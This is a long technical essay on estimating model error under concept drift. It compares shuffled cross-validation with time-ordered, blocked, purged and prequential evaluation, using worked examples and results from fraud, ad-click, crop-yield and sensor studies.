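# Time-ordered and prequential evaluation of models under concept drift, compared with shuffled cross-validation

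## What drifts, what is deployed, and which error is wanted

A machine-learning model is trained on past cases and then used on later ones. If the process that generates the cases has changed in the meantime, which researchers call concept drift, the model can make more errors in use than in testing. Credit-card payments are a standard example, because cardholders shop differently during the holidays and fraudsters keep inventing new schemes.

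Before deploying a model, people want to estimate its error. The standard method is cross-validation, which splits past data into parts and tests a model on each part after training it on the others. The split is usually random and ignores dates. Time-ordered methods train only on data from before the cases they test on. Choosing between the two requires being fairly precise about what changes over time, which model's error we want to estimate, and over what period.

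### Loss, risk and drift

Write $x$ for the inputs of a case and $y$ for its label, the answer the model $f$ should give. A loss $\ell(f(x), y)$ puts a number on one mistake. In classification it is often 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Let $P_t$ be the joint distribution of inputs and labels at time $t$. The risk of the model at that time is its expected loss on cases from $P_t$:

$$L_t(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_t}\,[\ell(f(x), y)]$$

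Even a model that nobody touches can have a different risk in June than in January, because $P_t$ has moved.

Gama, Žliobaitė and colleagues (2013), in *A Survey on Concept Drift Adaptation*, define drift between two dates as any difference between the joint distributions of inputs and labels at those dates. Their example is a classifier that sorts property news into relevant and not relevant for a reader looking for a flat. If the news site hires a new editor, the writing style changes but the reader still wants the same articles, so only the inputs have drifted. If a crisis brings more articles about dwelling houses and fewer about holiday homes, the class proportions have drifted. If the reader buys a home and starts planning a holiday, an article that was relevant last week no longer is. This change in the label given the input is called "real" drift, and the operator needs fresh labels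 to detect it because the articles themselves don't show it.

The joint distribution factors as $P_t(x,y) = P_t(x)\,P_t(y \mid x)$, and *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020) classifies drift by whether the first factor, the second or both change. A change in $P_t(x)$ alters how often each kind of case occurs, while a change in $P_t(y \mid x)$, called real drift, alters how often the model is wrong on a given kind of case. A change in the inputs can therefore make a model look better. Suppose the news classifier errs on 5% of articles about dwelling houses and 20% of articles about holiday homes. With equal numbers of each, its risk is 12.5%. If the crisis shifts the mix to 80% dwelling houses and 20% holiday homes, the risk falls to 8%, although neither the model nor the reader's tastes have changed.

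A change in class shares is real drift, by the definition above, when the inputs leave the label uncertain. For example, if the overall odds of fraud double while fraudulent and honest payments each look the same as before, then by Bayes' rule the odds that any particular payment is fraudulent also double, so $P_t(y \mid x)$ changes. In the news example, an article's topic determines its label, so a change in the shares leaves $P_t(y \mid x)$ unchanged.

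Drift in the inputs alone can make cross-validation too optimistic, although it is often considered harmless because the correct decision for each input doesn't change. In *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings*, Hornung, Nalenz and colleagues (2023) simulated data in which only the inputs drifted. Cross-validation was too optimistic for random forests, which extrapolate badly to input values outside their training data. It was not too optimistic for linear models, but the true relationship in the simulation was linear, so they had the right form. Whether such drift is harmless seems to depend at least as much on the model as on the drift.

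Drift also follows different patterns over time. It is abrupt if the purchase goes through and the reader stops searching for flats the same day. It is gradual if the reader goes back and forth for some weeks, opening fewer articles about flats each time. It is incremental if the reader's budget rises slowly and slightly more expensive homes become relevant each month, with many small steps between the old state and the new. It is recurring if an earlier state returns, such as an interest in holiday homes every spring. A single article opened for a friend is an outlier, and a model should not adapt to it. Real streams often mix these patterns, so it is hard to say in general how far back a test result remains informative.

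### Deployed error

The deployed error is the average loss a model makes on the cases it meets in use, over a stated period and under a stated retraining schedule. If $n$ cases arrive in the period, case $i$ arrives at time $t_i$, and $f_t$ is the model in service at time $t$, then

$$D = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f_{t_i}(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Its expected value is an average of $L_t(f_t)$ over the period, with busier days weighted more heavily. This average depends on $P_t$, which outside conditions determine, and on $f_t$, which the operator strongly influences. If the model is frozen, $f_t$ stays the same throughout. If it is updated, it either keeps learning or is replaced by a retrained model.

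The operator chooses the length of the training window. As Hornung and colleagues point out, a short window leaves too few cases to fit a stable model, and a long one includes cases that no longer resemble the present. The retraining interval and the label delay (the time until the true answer arrives) determine the horizon, which is the time from the end of the training data to the prediction. With a constant label delay of $d$ days and retraining every $R$ days, the newest labelled case is $d$ days old on the day of retraining and $d + R$ days old just before the next retraining, so the horizon runs from $d$ to $d + R$. With a week's delay, daily retraining gives horizons of seven to eight days, monthly retraining gives seven to about 37, and a model frozen for a year reaches 372. In this example, testing the model on the day right after its training data end measures its performance at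 a shorter horizon than any it will have in use.

How much this matters depends on how fast the stream drifts. Hornung and colleagues simulated a distribution that moved steadily across ten equal "seasons", trained on the first eight, and tracked the true error to the end of the tenth. The error tended to rise quickly after the eighth season, and they advise frequent retraining. However, the simulated drift continued to the end, and they note that if it had stopped earlier, the ninth and tenth seasons would have shown the same error.

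It is also ambiguous which model the error belongs to. Hornung and colleagues distinguish the prediction error of one fitted model from the generalization error, which averages over all the models a learning procedure might produce from different training sets of the same size. Practitioners usually want the prediction error, but cross-validation is better suited to estimating the generalization error because it fits a new model in every fold. The two errors should be close if the distribution is stable. Deployed error under regular retraining is an intermediate case, because it averages over several models, but only those that go into service.

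In fraud detection, two deployed errors can differ greatly on the same stream. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues) describes how such a system runs, based on an industrial partner's routine. A classifier trained on data up to yesterday ranks today's transactions by risk. Investigators phone the cardholders, but they can check only a few of the riskiest transactions (around 100 cards a day in the experiments). Labels for everything else arrive days or weeks later, when customers dispute a charge or enough time passes without a dispute. This delay measurably worsens performance. A classifier trained on the most recent week of transactions, with a full set of labels that would not be available in practice, beat one trained on about as many days ending a week earlier.

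Lebichot, Paldino and colleagues (2021), in *Incremental learning strategies for credit cards fraud detection*, compared maintenance schedules on about 50 million online transactions from 153 days, of which 0.2% were fraudulent. They used 61 days to build the initial model and 70 for testing, and left a seven-day gap for labels that would not yet have arrived. Every model in the table below is a neural network of the same design, scored on the same 70 days. "Retrained" means they discarded the old network and trained a new one on two months of data. "Updated" means they kept the network and trained it further on the newly labelled cases. AUPRC, the area under the precision–recall curve, measures how well a model ranks frauds ahead of legitimate payments. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one would score about 0.2% here.

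| Maintenance schedule | Mean AUPRC | Frauds among the 100 top-ranked alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Never updated | 6.71% | 20.44% |
| Retrained every 30 days | 6.53% | 20.18% |
| Retrained every day | 10.03% | 22.76% |
| Updated every 30 days | 9.70% | 23.32% |
| Updated every 7 days | 10.29% | 23.00% |
| Updated every day | 10.20% | 23.18% |

These are scores, so higher is better. The network updated daily had an AUPRC about 50% higher than the frozen one. Its advantage among the top 100 alerts was much smaller, under three percentage points, so the size of the gap depends on the measure as well as the update schedule. An evaluation that reports one figure for "the model" on this stream omits this important variation.

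The frozen network was in service for only 70 days, while a model replaced once a year spends about four fifths of its service life beyond that point. I would not use this table to estimate that model's error, since recurring drift might even bring back the patterns it learnt. Staleness also does not fully explain the results. Retraining every 30 days was no better than leaving the network frozen, while updating every 30 days came close to the daily schedules, even though the newest labels were equally old in both cases. The updated network may have gained from keeping what it had learnt earlier or from the extra training, but the comparison does not separate these effects.

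### Four ways to divide twelve months

Suppose an operator has a set of labelled cases from January to December and wants to estimate the error of a model that goes into use the following January.

Shuffled k-fold cross-validation assigns cases to $k$ folds at random. With five folds, each holds roughly a fifth of every month's cases. The model that scores a March case has therefore trained on about four fifths of the cases from April to December, which did not yet exist in March. The procedure uses the data thoroughly because it scores every case once, but no part of it resembles predicting next January, when only earlier cases are available for training.

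A single time-ordered holdout has one origin, the date at which training data end and testing begins. For example, it might train on January to September and test on October to December. Hornung and colleagues suggest a small test block at the very end when data are plentiful, because the latest cases are likely to resemble the next ones most. With few cases, the block has to be larger to keep the estimate from being too noisy, which leaves a smaller and older training set. To estimate the error further ahead, the operator can leave a gap between training and testing, but no split of twelve months of data can show how a model will do a full year after its training ends.

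Forward chaining repeats the holdout at several origins. In the growing-window version, the operator trains on January to June and tests on July, then trains on January to July and tests on August, and so on until December is the test month. That gives six models, each tested on one month. A six-month sliding window would instead train on February to July before testing on August. Forward chaining can closely mimic a monthly retraining schedule, but it never tests on data from the first half of the year.

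Prequential evaluation uses each case once to test the model and then once to train it. After a warm-up in January, the model predicts the first case of February, the operator scores the prediction, and the model trains on that case before predicting the next, continuing through the end of December. When labels come late, the training step has to wait for them. The result describes a model that keeps learning, so it doesn't measure how a model frozen in January would perform.

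The names overlap in the literature. Hornung and colleagues treat "prequential validation" and "time-series CV" as one method. In their simulation they retrain after each season, which is forward chaining in the sense used here. When each test block contains a single case, forward chaining is the same as prequential evaluation with full retraining at every step.

### Where the prequential idea comes from

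The word "prequential" is older than the study of data streams. The statistician Philip Dawid set out "the prequential approach" as a general proposal about statistical inference in *Present Position and Potential Developments* (1984), published in the Royal Statistical Society's journal. His later tutorial, *Prequential Analysis*, explains that the name combines "predictive" and "sequential". *Prequential probability*, by Dawid and Vovk, explains that one can judge a method of inference by turning it into a forecasting system and checking how well its successive one-step-ahead forecasts do. They add the principle that the verdict should depend only on the forecasts actually issued and the outcomes that followed, regardless of the strategy used to make the forecasts.

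Drift did not motivate the prequential approach, which Dawid compares with cross-validation on other grounds. Both methods keep a case from contributing to its own forecast. But in cross-validation, case A can help to forecast case B in one fold while B helps to forecast A in another, and Dawid regards this as an indirect source of optimism. In prequential evaluation, information passes only from earlier cases to later ones, and Dawid expects this to help even when the data have no natural order.

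Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues (2009), in *Issues in evaluation of stream learning algorithms*, applied the idea to models that learn continuously from a stream. They proposed tracking such a model over time with the prequential error, a running average of its losses. They acknowledged the known weakness that the plain average is pessimistic, because it still includes the mistakes the model made when it had seen hardly any data. To correct for this, they proposed averaging over a sliding window of recent losses, or multiplying the weight of each past loss at every step by a fading factor just below 1.

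Gama, Sebastião and Rodrigues extended their earlier work in a journal article, *On evaluating stream learning algorithms* (2013). They argued that cross-validation suits data sets of limited size with independent cases and a stable distribution, and does not apply to streams in which both the data and the model evolve. They also proved that the prequential error, with or without forgetting, converges to the lowest error achievable by any classifier. The proof assumes a stationary distribution and a learner that approaches this lowest achievable error as data accumulate. On a drifting stream the lowest achievable error can change, and the theorem does not guarantee that the prequential estimate follows that change.

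## Why shuffled cross-validation gives the wrong error under drift

Shuffled cross-validation gives the right error on average if each held-out case relates to its training data as a future case will relate to the deployed model's training data. Rabinowicz and Rosset (2019), in *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data*, proved this for squared error, and Yuval and Rosset (2025), in *Cross Validation for Correlated Data in Regression and Classification Models*, extended it to any loss. The argument is short. The loss on a test case depends only on that case and the training set, so if the pair has the same joint distribution in validation as in use, the expected loss is the same too. (This ignores a small pessimistic effect: each fold's model trains on slightly fewer cases than the final one.)

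Drift can break the condition in three ways. The test cases come from past periods, which may be easier or harder to predict than future ones. The training data include cases from the test case's own period and from later ones, so the model can interpolate, whereas in use it would have to forecast. And closely related rows, such as two payments on the same card a minute apart, can be split between the training and test sets. These problems often occur together, but fixing one can leave the others almost unchanged.

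### The test cases come from a mixture of past periods

Since random folds all share the record's mix of periods, the expected shuffled estimate over $T$ periods of equal size is close to

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} L_t(f)$$

where $f$ is a model that has learnt from the same mix. Deployed error averages $L_t$ over periods after $T$ instead. As Baranovski (2026), in *Fold Weighting for Cross-Validation Under Continuous Distributional Drift*, points out, the estimate then describes a mixture of past distributions and often not the one the model will face.

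Suppose that the label in period $t$ is $0.02t$ plus noise with mean zero and variance 1. The record covers periods 1 to 100, with many rows in each, and the model always predicts the mean label of its training data. In every shuffled fold, this mean is about $0.02 \times 50.5 = 1.01$. The test rows come from all 100 periods, so the expected squared error is the noise variance plus the variance of the trend:

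$$1 + 0.02^2 \times \frac{100^2 - 1}{12} \approx 1.33$$

The operator now trains the model on all 100 periods and uses it in periods 101 to 110. It still predicts 1.01, but the average level in those periods is 2.11. The deployed error is

$$1 + (2.11 - 1.01)^2 + 0.003 \approx 2.21$$

where 0.003 is the variance of the trend within the ten periods. A model trained only on periods 91 to 100 would predict 1.91 instead, and its error would be $1 + 0.2^2 + 0.003 \approx 1.04$.

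| Deployed model | Shuffled estimate | Deployed error, periods 101–110 | Estimation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all 100 periods | 1.33 | 2.21 | −0.88 |
| Trained on the last 10 periods | 1.33 | 1.04 | +0.29 |

The same figure, 1.33, is much too low for one model and too high for the other. The second row describes a team that validates on its full record and then retrains on recent data before launch. If the team shuffled only the last ten periods, it would get about 1.003, which is slightly too low but much closer. The sign of the bias also depends on how long the model is used. If the team used the recent-window model for 50 periods, its average error would rise to about 1.44, and 1.33 would be too low for this model as well.

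The operator can't detect the problem by comparing folds. With 1,000 rows per period and normally distributed noise, the scores of five random folds would have a standard deviation of only about 0.013, because every fold contains the same mixture. More rows would bring the scores closer together around the same wrong value.

In this example the trained model goes stale. The future can also be harder to predict in itself, even for a model with perfect knowledge of it. Schnaubelt (2019), in *A comparison of machine learning model validation schemes for non-stationary time series*, derived an approximation that separates the two effects for a simple autoregression, a series in which each value equals a coefficient $\varphi$ times the previous value plus fresh noise. If the coefficient is $\varphi_{\text{train}}$ in the training period and $\varphi_{\text{test}}$ in the test period, and the model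 has $n$ training cases, the share of variance it predicts is roughly

$$R^2 \approx \varphi_{\text{test}}^2 - (\varphi_{\text{test}} - \varphi_{\text{train}})^2 - \frac{1 - \varphi_{\text{train}}^2}{n}$$

This version leaves out a term for the curvature of the drift within the training window. The first term is the best achievable score in the test period, the second is the penalty for using an outdated coefficient, and the third is estimation error, which shrinks with more data. Suppose the coefficient was 0.8 throughout a long record and falls to 0.6 at deployment. Shuffled validation gives an $R^2$ of about 0.64, but the deployed model achieves $0.36 - 0.04 = 0.32$. Most of the fall comes from the series becoming less predictable, so even immediate retraining would recover only 0.04 of it.

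As Baranovski notes, if a fixed model's loss always lies between 0 and $M$, its average losses under two distributions differ by at most $M$ times their total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. With 0–1 loss and a distance of 0.1, the error rate can differ by up to ten percentage points. The bound is hard to use in advance because nobody has observed the future distribution.

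Keeping the folds in time order doesn't necessarily solve this problem. Baranovski also simulated a record in which the most useful of four features gradually changed, and selected a feature by cross-validation that always trained on earlier periods and tested on the next one. When every fold counted equally and the record was long, this procedure chose the worst feature for deployment, because most of the folds came from periods when that feature was best.

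### The model interpolates where it should forecast

The next example removes the trend, so that no past period is systematically easier than a future one. The level of the label follows a random walk, moving up or down in each period by a random step with variance 0.25. Each row's label is the current level plus noise with variance 1. The model takes the period as an input and learns a separate level for each period, as a decision tree could by splitting on the date.

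Shuffling puts most rows from the test row's own period in the training set. If there are $m$ such training rows, the model estimates the period's level as their mean, and its expected squared error is $1 + 1/m$, or 1.01 when $m = 100$.

In use, the model has no rows from the period it is predicting. The best it can do is carry the last known level forward, which is also what a tree does with a date beyond the end of its training data. After $h$ periods, the level has taken $h$ unknown steps, so the expected error is

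$$1 + 0.25h$$

At a horizon of four periods this is 2, about twice the shuffled figure. Shuffled validation measures how well the model has learnt the past levels, which it has done almost perfectly. *Machine Learning in weakly nonlinear systems* (2021), a case study on wave heights, describes this as remembering the outputs instead of extrapolating them.

The error here depends on the forecast horizon. It would be 1.25 one period ahead and 4 twelve periods ahead. Shuffled cross-validation can't represent this difference because a shuffled test row has no horizon, since its training data come from both before and after it.

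This can happen even when the date is not among the inputs. A steadily rising invoice number, a software version or the day's exchange rate can also indicate roughly when a row occurred, so deleting the date column may not help much. Such inputs can be useful in deployment, so removing all of them isn't obviously right. The operator has to test them under the conditions in which the model will be used.

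### Shuffling can choose the wrong model

Shuffled validation can lead the operator to choose the wrong model, because it understates some models' errors more than others. In the random-walk example, suppose a second model ignores the period and uses a measurement that tracks the current level with an error variance of 0.5. Its squared error is 1.5 in any period, past or future. Under shuffled validation, the model that learns each period's level appears better, with a squared error of about 1.0. Four periods ahead, however, the period-based model's error is 2.0, so the second model is better. The two models tie two periods ahead, and the period-based model is the better choice if new labels arrive every period without delay.

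Shuffled validation also misleads feature selection. A model that can use both the period and the measurement will rely almost entirely on the period during training, because the period gives the level almost exactly and the measurement gives it only roughly. The measurement then appears to add nearly nothing under shuffled validation. If an operator drops it to simplify the system, the model loses the only input that would have kept working.

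Some evidence of this comes from real data. *TabReD* (2024), a benchmark of prediction tasks on tables of data, compared time-based and shuffled splits of equal size and found that the ranking of methods changed. Gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees, did relatively better under shuffling. One explanation in *TabReD* is that these models exploit leaked information about time, though the comparison doesn't establish this.

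However, a random split can be useful for choosing a model even when its error estimate is wrong. *Understanding the Limits of Deep Tabular Methods with Temporal Shift* (2025) compared ways of choosing validation rows for model selection, always using later rows for the final test. Relative to an earlier time-based baseline, random validation rows improved performance about as much as the study's own time-based scheme. Both let the model train on rows right up to the test period, which probably explains much of the gain. But the scores became less stable, with their standard deviation rising by 154% with random validation rows and by 17% with the study's scheme.

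### Related rows fall on both sides of the split

Shuffled validation can also underestimate the error without any long-term drift, if some rows resemble each other more than they will resemble future rows. Hornung and colleagues consider an extreme case in which all rows from the same cluster, such as a household, are identical. A random split then puts copies of the same row in the training and test sets. Rows that are similar but not identical cause a milder version of this problem. The usual remedy is grouped cross-validation, which keeps all rows from a cluster in the same fold.

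For squared error, the size of the effect depends on how strongly predictions covary with labels. Yuval and Rosset's result reduces to

$$\text{error on new cases} - \text{expected shuffled estimate} = 2\left[\operatorname{Cov}(\hat{y}_{\text{cv}}, y_{\text{cv}}) - \operatorname{Cov}(\hat{y}_{\text{new}}, y_{\text{new}})\right]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, "cv" denotes a held-out row and "new" a future one. If a held-out row shares something with its training data that a new row won't share, the first covariance is larger and the shuffled estimate is too low. The derivation assumes that held-out and new labels have the same overall distribution, so the formula corrects for related rows but not for a mixture of past periods.

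Suppose there are ten days of data with many rows each. Each day has an independent random effect with variance 1, and each row adds noise with variance 1. A model that predicts the overall training mean has an error of about 1.9 under shuffled cross-validation and about 2.1 on a new day. The gap is small because the test row's day contributes only a tenth of the mean, and with 100 days it would shrink to 0.02. If the model can identify the day, its shuffled error drops to about 1.0. It has no estimate of a new day's effect, so it predicts the overall mean there and its error is still 2.1.

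Hornung and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated clustered data. When every feature varied freely within clusters, ordinary cross-validation gave slightly lower errors than the grouped version with ten clusters, and there was no notable difference with 50. When one feature was constant within each cluster, as family income is within a household, ordinary cross-validation often gave considerably lower errors. Related rows seem to distort the estimate mainly when the model can recognise which rows belong together.

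The choice to keep each cluster entirely in training or entirely in test depends on which cases are expected in deployment. If next month's payments will come mostly from cards already in the training data, a test that excludes those cards overstates the error, but a model for new customers needs such a test. If the population is mixed, an operator could measure the error on known and new cards separately and weight the results by their expected shares.

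Related rows and interpolation overlap, and both appear as excess covariance in Yuval and Rosset's formula. In practice, to deal with related rows, the operator only has to remove the test row's relatives from the training set, but turning interpolation into forecasting requires removing every row after the test row.

### Blocked, modified, hv-blocked and purged folds

Statisticians have proposed several kinds of cross-validation that separate the test rows from their neighbours in time. All of these methods keep the main advantage of cross-validation, which is testing on nearly every row, but also train on data from after the test rows.

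Blocked cross-validation divides the record into $k$ contiguous blocks without shuffling. Each block serves once as the test set while the model trains on the rest. Only test rows near a block boundary have close neighbours in the training set. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) describes contiguous folds as the usual approach for stationary time series, whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time.

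Modified cross-validation shuffles the rows, then deletes every training row within a chosen time range of any test row. Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič (2019), in *Evaluating time series forecasting models*, warn that this can leave too little data to fit the model. For example, with one row per period, five folds and a range of five periods on each side, a training row is kept only if all ten of its neighbours are outside the test fold, which has a probability of $0.8^{10}$, or about 11%. With many rows per period, as in the examples above, nearly every period contains a test row, so almost no training rows are left.

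The hv-blocked version, which Racine proposed in 2000, instead tests on a block of $2v + 1$ consecutive observations and leaves another $h$ observations on each side out of training. In the original procedure, the block moves forward one observation at a time, which requires a new model at every step. Schnaubelt describes a variant that needs less computation, with $k$ fixed blocks and gaps of $h$. The gap should be large enough that observations at least $h$ apart are roughly independent, but no such distance exists for a random walk.

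Purged cross-validation, which Marcos López de Prado developed for financial data in 2017, deals with labels that take time to form. Suppose the label is whether a customer cancels within 30 days. Two rows for the same customer a day apart share 29 days, so their labels will nearly always agree. If June is the test block, its labels depend on events from 1 June to 30 July. Purging removes every training row whose 30 days overlap that span, from about 2 May to 30 July. An optional "embargo" removes a further stretch after the test block, in case its events have delayed effects. The model still trains on rows from August to December, which come after the test block.

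In the drifting-mean example, replacing the shuffle with ten blocks of ten periods raises the estimate only from 1.33 to 1.41, still well below the all-history model's deployed error of 2.21. Removing neighbouring rows from the training data hardly changes a model that predicts an overall mean, and the test cases still come from the same past periods.

In the random-walk example, blocking helps more. If the operator holds out seven periods from the middle of the record, the model can draw a straight line between the known levels on either side. For a period $d$ steps after the last known level on the left, and $8 - d$ before the first one on the right, the error variance of the level is

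$$0.25 \times \frac{d(8-d)}{8}$$

Averaged over the block, this gives a squared error of 1.375. Forecasting the same seven periods from earlier data alone gives 2, while shuffling gives about 1. Widening the gap between training and test periods raises the estimate, but the model still benefits from training on later data. If the nearest training periods are $d$ steps away on both sides, the interpolated level has an error variance of $0.125d$, half that of a forecast $d$ steps ahead. An operator could widen the gap until the two errors matched, but would need to know the pattern of drift to choose the right width.

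Schnaubelt's simulations show the same limits to what blocking can repair. Each of 1,000 runs generated a series of 10,000 observations, estimated a model's error from the first 80% and compared the estimate with the model's actual error on the last 20%. The table gives the average estimation bias for linear regression, in percentage points of unexplained variance. Negative values mean the estimate was too optimistic.

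| Series | Random folds | Blocked folds | Blocked folds with gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | +0.04 | +0.19 | +0.19 |
| Mean follows a random walk | −9.57 | −2.46 | −2.43 |
| Coefficients fade by 10% | −3.19 | −2.95 | −2.95 |

Blocking removed about three quarters of the bias when the mean drifted. Part of that improvement may come from the measure, which divides the squared error by the variance of the labels. Random folds span the whole record, so the drifting mean increases their label variance and lowers the measured error. When the coefficients faded, blocking made hardly any difference. Earlier stretches of those series were more predictable than the last one, so testing on them gives a lower error however the folds are arranged. The gaps of five observations had almost no effect in any row, as expected with test blocks of 800.

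### When shuffling is sound

The standard justification for shuffling is that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one fixed distribution are the usual example. If future cases belong to the same exchangeable sequence, their dates carry no information, and shuffling makes better use of the data than a time-ordered split.

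Rabinowicz and Rosset emphasise that exchangeability is sufficient but not necessary for cross-validation to be valid, and that correlation alone doesn't invalidate it. Suppose a model will predict new cases from the same cities as its training data. A random split reproduces the relationship that will hold in use if each city's effect stays the same, but not if the effects have changed by the time the model is used. By the same reasoning, shuffling suits an operator who wants to fill in missing labels at random points in last year's record, because that task is interpolation.

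Some time series are a less obvious exception. In *A note on the validity of cross-validation for evaluating autoregressive time series*, Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018) showed that standard k-fold cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which predict the next value of a series from its own recent values, provided the series is stationary and the model's errors are uncorrelated.

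The label of a test row reappears as an input in the training rows that follow it. Training on these rows gives no unfair help in predicting the label if the model includes enough past values, because the part of each label that those values don't explain is then noise, uncorrelated between neighbouring rows. With too few past values, the model's errors are correlated across nearby rows, and the shuffled estimate can be too low.

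An analyst can check for this with the R function in Caceres and Hyndman's *CVar*. The function runs k-fold cross-validation on an autoregressive model, with random or blocked folds, and applies a Ljung–Box test for correlation among the residuals over a chosen number of lags (24 by default). According to Quantargo's *k-fold Cross-Validation applied to an autoregressive model*, a copy of the function's documentation, a significant result suggests that the model is underfitting, and the analyst should not use the cross-validated error.

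When the conditions hold, shuffling has an advantage. On the stationary autoregressions in Schnaubelt's study, random folds had the smallest mean squared estimation error of the eight schemes for linear regression. Bergmeir and colleagues also found cross-validation more accurate than out-of-sample testing in simulations with stationary series of 200 values. Cerqueira and colleagues object that this comparison favoured cross-validation because it averaged over several folds, while the out-of-sample method had only one test block. They also doubt that results from stationary, mostly artificial series apply to real ones.

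The residual check covers only part of the condition. In Schnaubelt's series with fading coefficients, the models had five past values as inputs, enough for every process in the study, but the estimate from random folds was still 3.19 points too optimistic because the coefficients kept changing. Even if the residuals look clean and the coefficients have been steady for years, the analyst has to assume that the coefficients will stay steady after deployment.

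## How far shuffled and time-ordered scores differ in practice

The gap between random-split and time-ordered scores varies widely across published comparisons. In some, the two scores are almost the same. In one, a model scored nearly perfectly under a random split but did worse than a constant guess when its developers held out whole years. Occasionally the time-ordered score is better. The causes also vary, and some of the largest gaps have little to do with drift.

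### Ad clicks over ten days

Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, compared random and time-ordered splits on 40.4 million ad impressions from ten days in October 2014, about 17% of which led to a click. A logistic regression and two neural networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, predicted the probability of a click. In the time-ordered tests, Liu trained each model on five days and tested it on the next four. The training data ended on 25 October in the first test and a day later in the second. The random split drew training and test impressions from all ten days. Liu trained every model three times with different random seeds.

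The study's two main measures were AUC and calibration error. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen clicked impression above a randomly chosen unclicked one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration error measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the click rates. Liu sorted the predictions into 15 bins, compared the mean prediction in each bin with the share of clicks, and averaged the differences. A bin with a mean prediction of 20% and a click rate of 19% contributes a difference of 0.01. Advertising systems set a bid by multiplying the predicted probability by the value of a click, so a model that ranks ads well can still produce the wrong bids if its probabilities are off.

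The table shows one seed's results for the nearest test day after each origin. The same random-split scores serve as the comparison for both.

| Model | AUC: random | AUC: origin 1 | AUC: origin 2 | Calibration error: random | Calibration error: origin 1 | Calibration error: origin 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.7455 | 0.7320 | 0.7457 | 0.0051 | 0.0092 | 0.0097 |
| DeepFM | 0.7570 | 0.7431 | 0.7562 | 0.0038 | 0.0069 | 0.0040 |
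| DCN-v2 | 0.7549 | 0.7408 | 0.7558 | 0.0051 | 0.0070 | 0.0044 |

At the first origin, every model's AUC was about 0.014 higher under the random split than in the time-ordered test, and its calibration error was only 55% to 74% as large. At the second, the AUC gap disappeared, and DCN-v2 was better calibrated in the time-ordered test. The networks' calibration results also depended on the seed. At the first origin, DCN-v2's calibration error under the random split ranged from 58% to 104% of its time-ordered error, compared with 55% to 62% for logistic regression.

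Across all the test days, the random split gave the lower calibration error in 20 to 23 of the 24 combinations of model, origin and day, depending on the seed. The error did not grow steadily with distance from the training data. For logistic regression at the first origin, it averaged 0.0091, 0.0116, 0.0082 and 0.0057 on the four successive days, so the model was best calibrated on the furthest day. More recent training data did not reliably reduce the error either. On both 28 and 29 October, the logistic regression whose training data ended a day later had the higher calibration error.

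### Copied rows and overlapping windows

*Crop Yield Prediction for Punjab, Pakistan* (Asif, Asif and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap. The team predicted wheat and maize yields from a public table of 414 rows covering 1990 to 2013. Gradient-boosted trees had an $R^2$ of 0.994 under random five-fold cross-validation. When the team held out whole years, the same model had an $R^2$ of −0.20 on the same rows, which is worse than always predicting the mean yield.

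The table contained only 46 distinct observations. Someone had joined it to a file with nine temperature readings per year, so each crop's yearly yield appeared nine times, and random folds put copies of the same yield in both the training and test sets. After the team removed the copies, random folds gave an $R^2$ of 0.54, so the copying accounts for much of the original gap. Holding out whole years lowered the score to 0.24, and forward chaining lowered it to −0.40.

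The next table gives errors, in tonnes per hectare, on the 46 distinct observations. Forward chaining tests only on 1998 to 2013, so its column is not strictly comparable with the others.

| Model | Random folds | Whole years held out | Forward chaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line trend for each crop | 0.240 | 0.243 | 0.317 |
| Boosted trees without the year | 0.503 | 0.651 | 0.817 |
| Random forest with the year | 0.168 | 0.141 | 0.333 |

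Holding out whole years still lets a model interpolate, as other blocked folds do. The random forest easily beats the straight-line trend when whole years are held out, but does only about as well as the trend under forward chaining. The team found the same pattern in a longer table that runs to 2024. With whole years held out, the forest's error was 0.202 and the trend's was 0.292. Under forward chaining, the errors were 0.336 and 0.339.

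Overlapping measurements can have much the same effect as copied rows. In *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift*, Platte, Thomanek and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks to recognise places in an old silver mine from a smartphone's magnetic readings. Two people walked the galleries with three phones. Each case was a window of up to 700 readings, or 14 seconds, and successive windows could start one reading apart. Two 700-reading windows that start one reading apart share 99.86% of their readings.

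The team trained 112 configurations under each of three splits and measured precision, the share of a model's predictions for a place that are correct, averaged over 95 combinations of place and walking direction. The median was 0.992 under a random split, 0.797 when the test phone was new to the model, and 0.532 when both the phone and the person were new. Overlap between windows explains part of the difference. Starting the windows 100 readings apart instead of two lowered the random-split score by a median of 0.256, although it also left fewer windows for training. All the recordings came from one measurement campaign, so the gaps are weak evidence about the effect of change over time.

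Platte and colleagues returned after 34 months and tested the old models on new recordings. For models that used the three components of the magnetic field, median precision on a new person fell from 0.656 in the first campaign to 0.187, averaged over all the original classes. Only 42 of the 95 classes were still accessible, and precision on those was 0.422, so about half the apparent drop came from places that nobody could visit. The phone was also a newer model, and the team had to reconstruct the positions of markers that had been taken down. The fall to 0.422 is therefore an upper limit on the loss caused by changes in the magnetic signatures themselves.

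The random split was also nearly useless for choosing a configuration. When one set of inputs that failed under every split is excluded, the random split's ranking of configurations had a correlation of −0.05 with the ranking on a new phone and −0.11 with the ranking on a new person. Those two rankings had a correlation of 0.82 with each other.

### Drifting sensors and old job histories

*Breath-Dx* (Poddiakov, Kruzhilov and colleagues, 2026) reports on breath sensor recordings from 1,234 people at two clinics over 13 weeks. For each diagnosis, the team reserved certain weeks for testing and trained on the others. AUC fell from 0.812 with a random split to 0.746 with the reserved weeks for lung cancer, from 0.751 to 0.698 for hepatitis, from 0.831 to 0.767 for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and from 0.674 to 0.600 for recognising healthy participants. Each person contributed only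 one sample, so repeated patients can't explain these drops.

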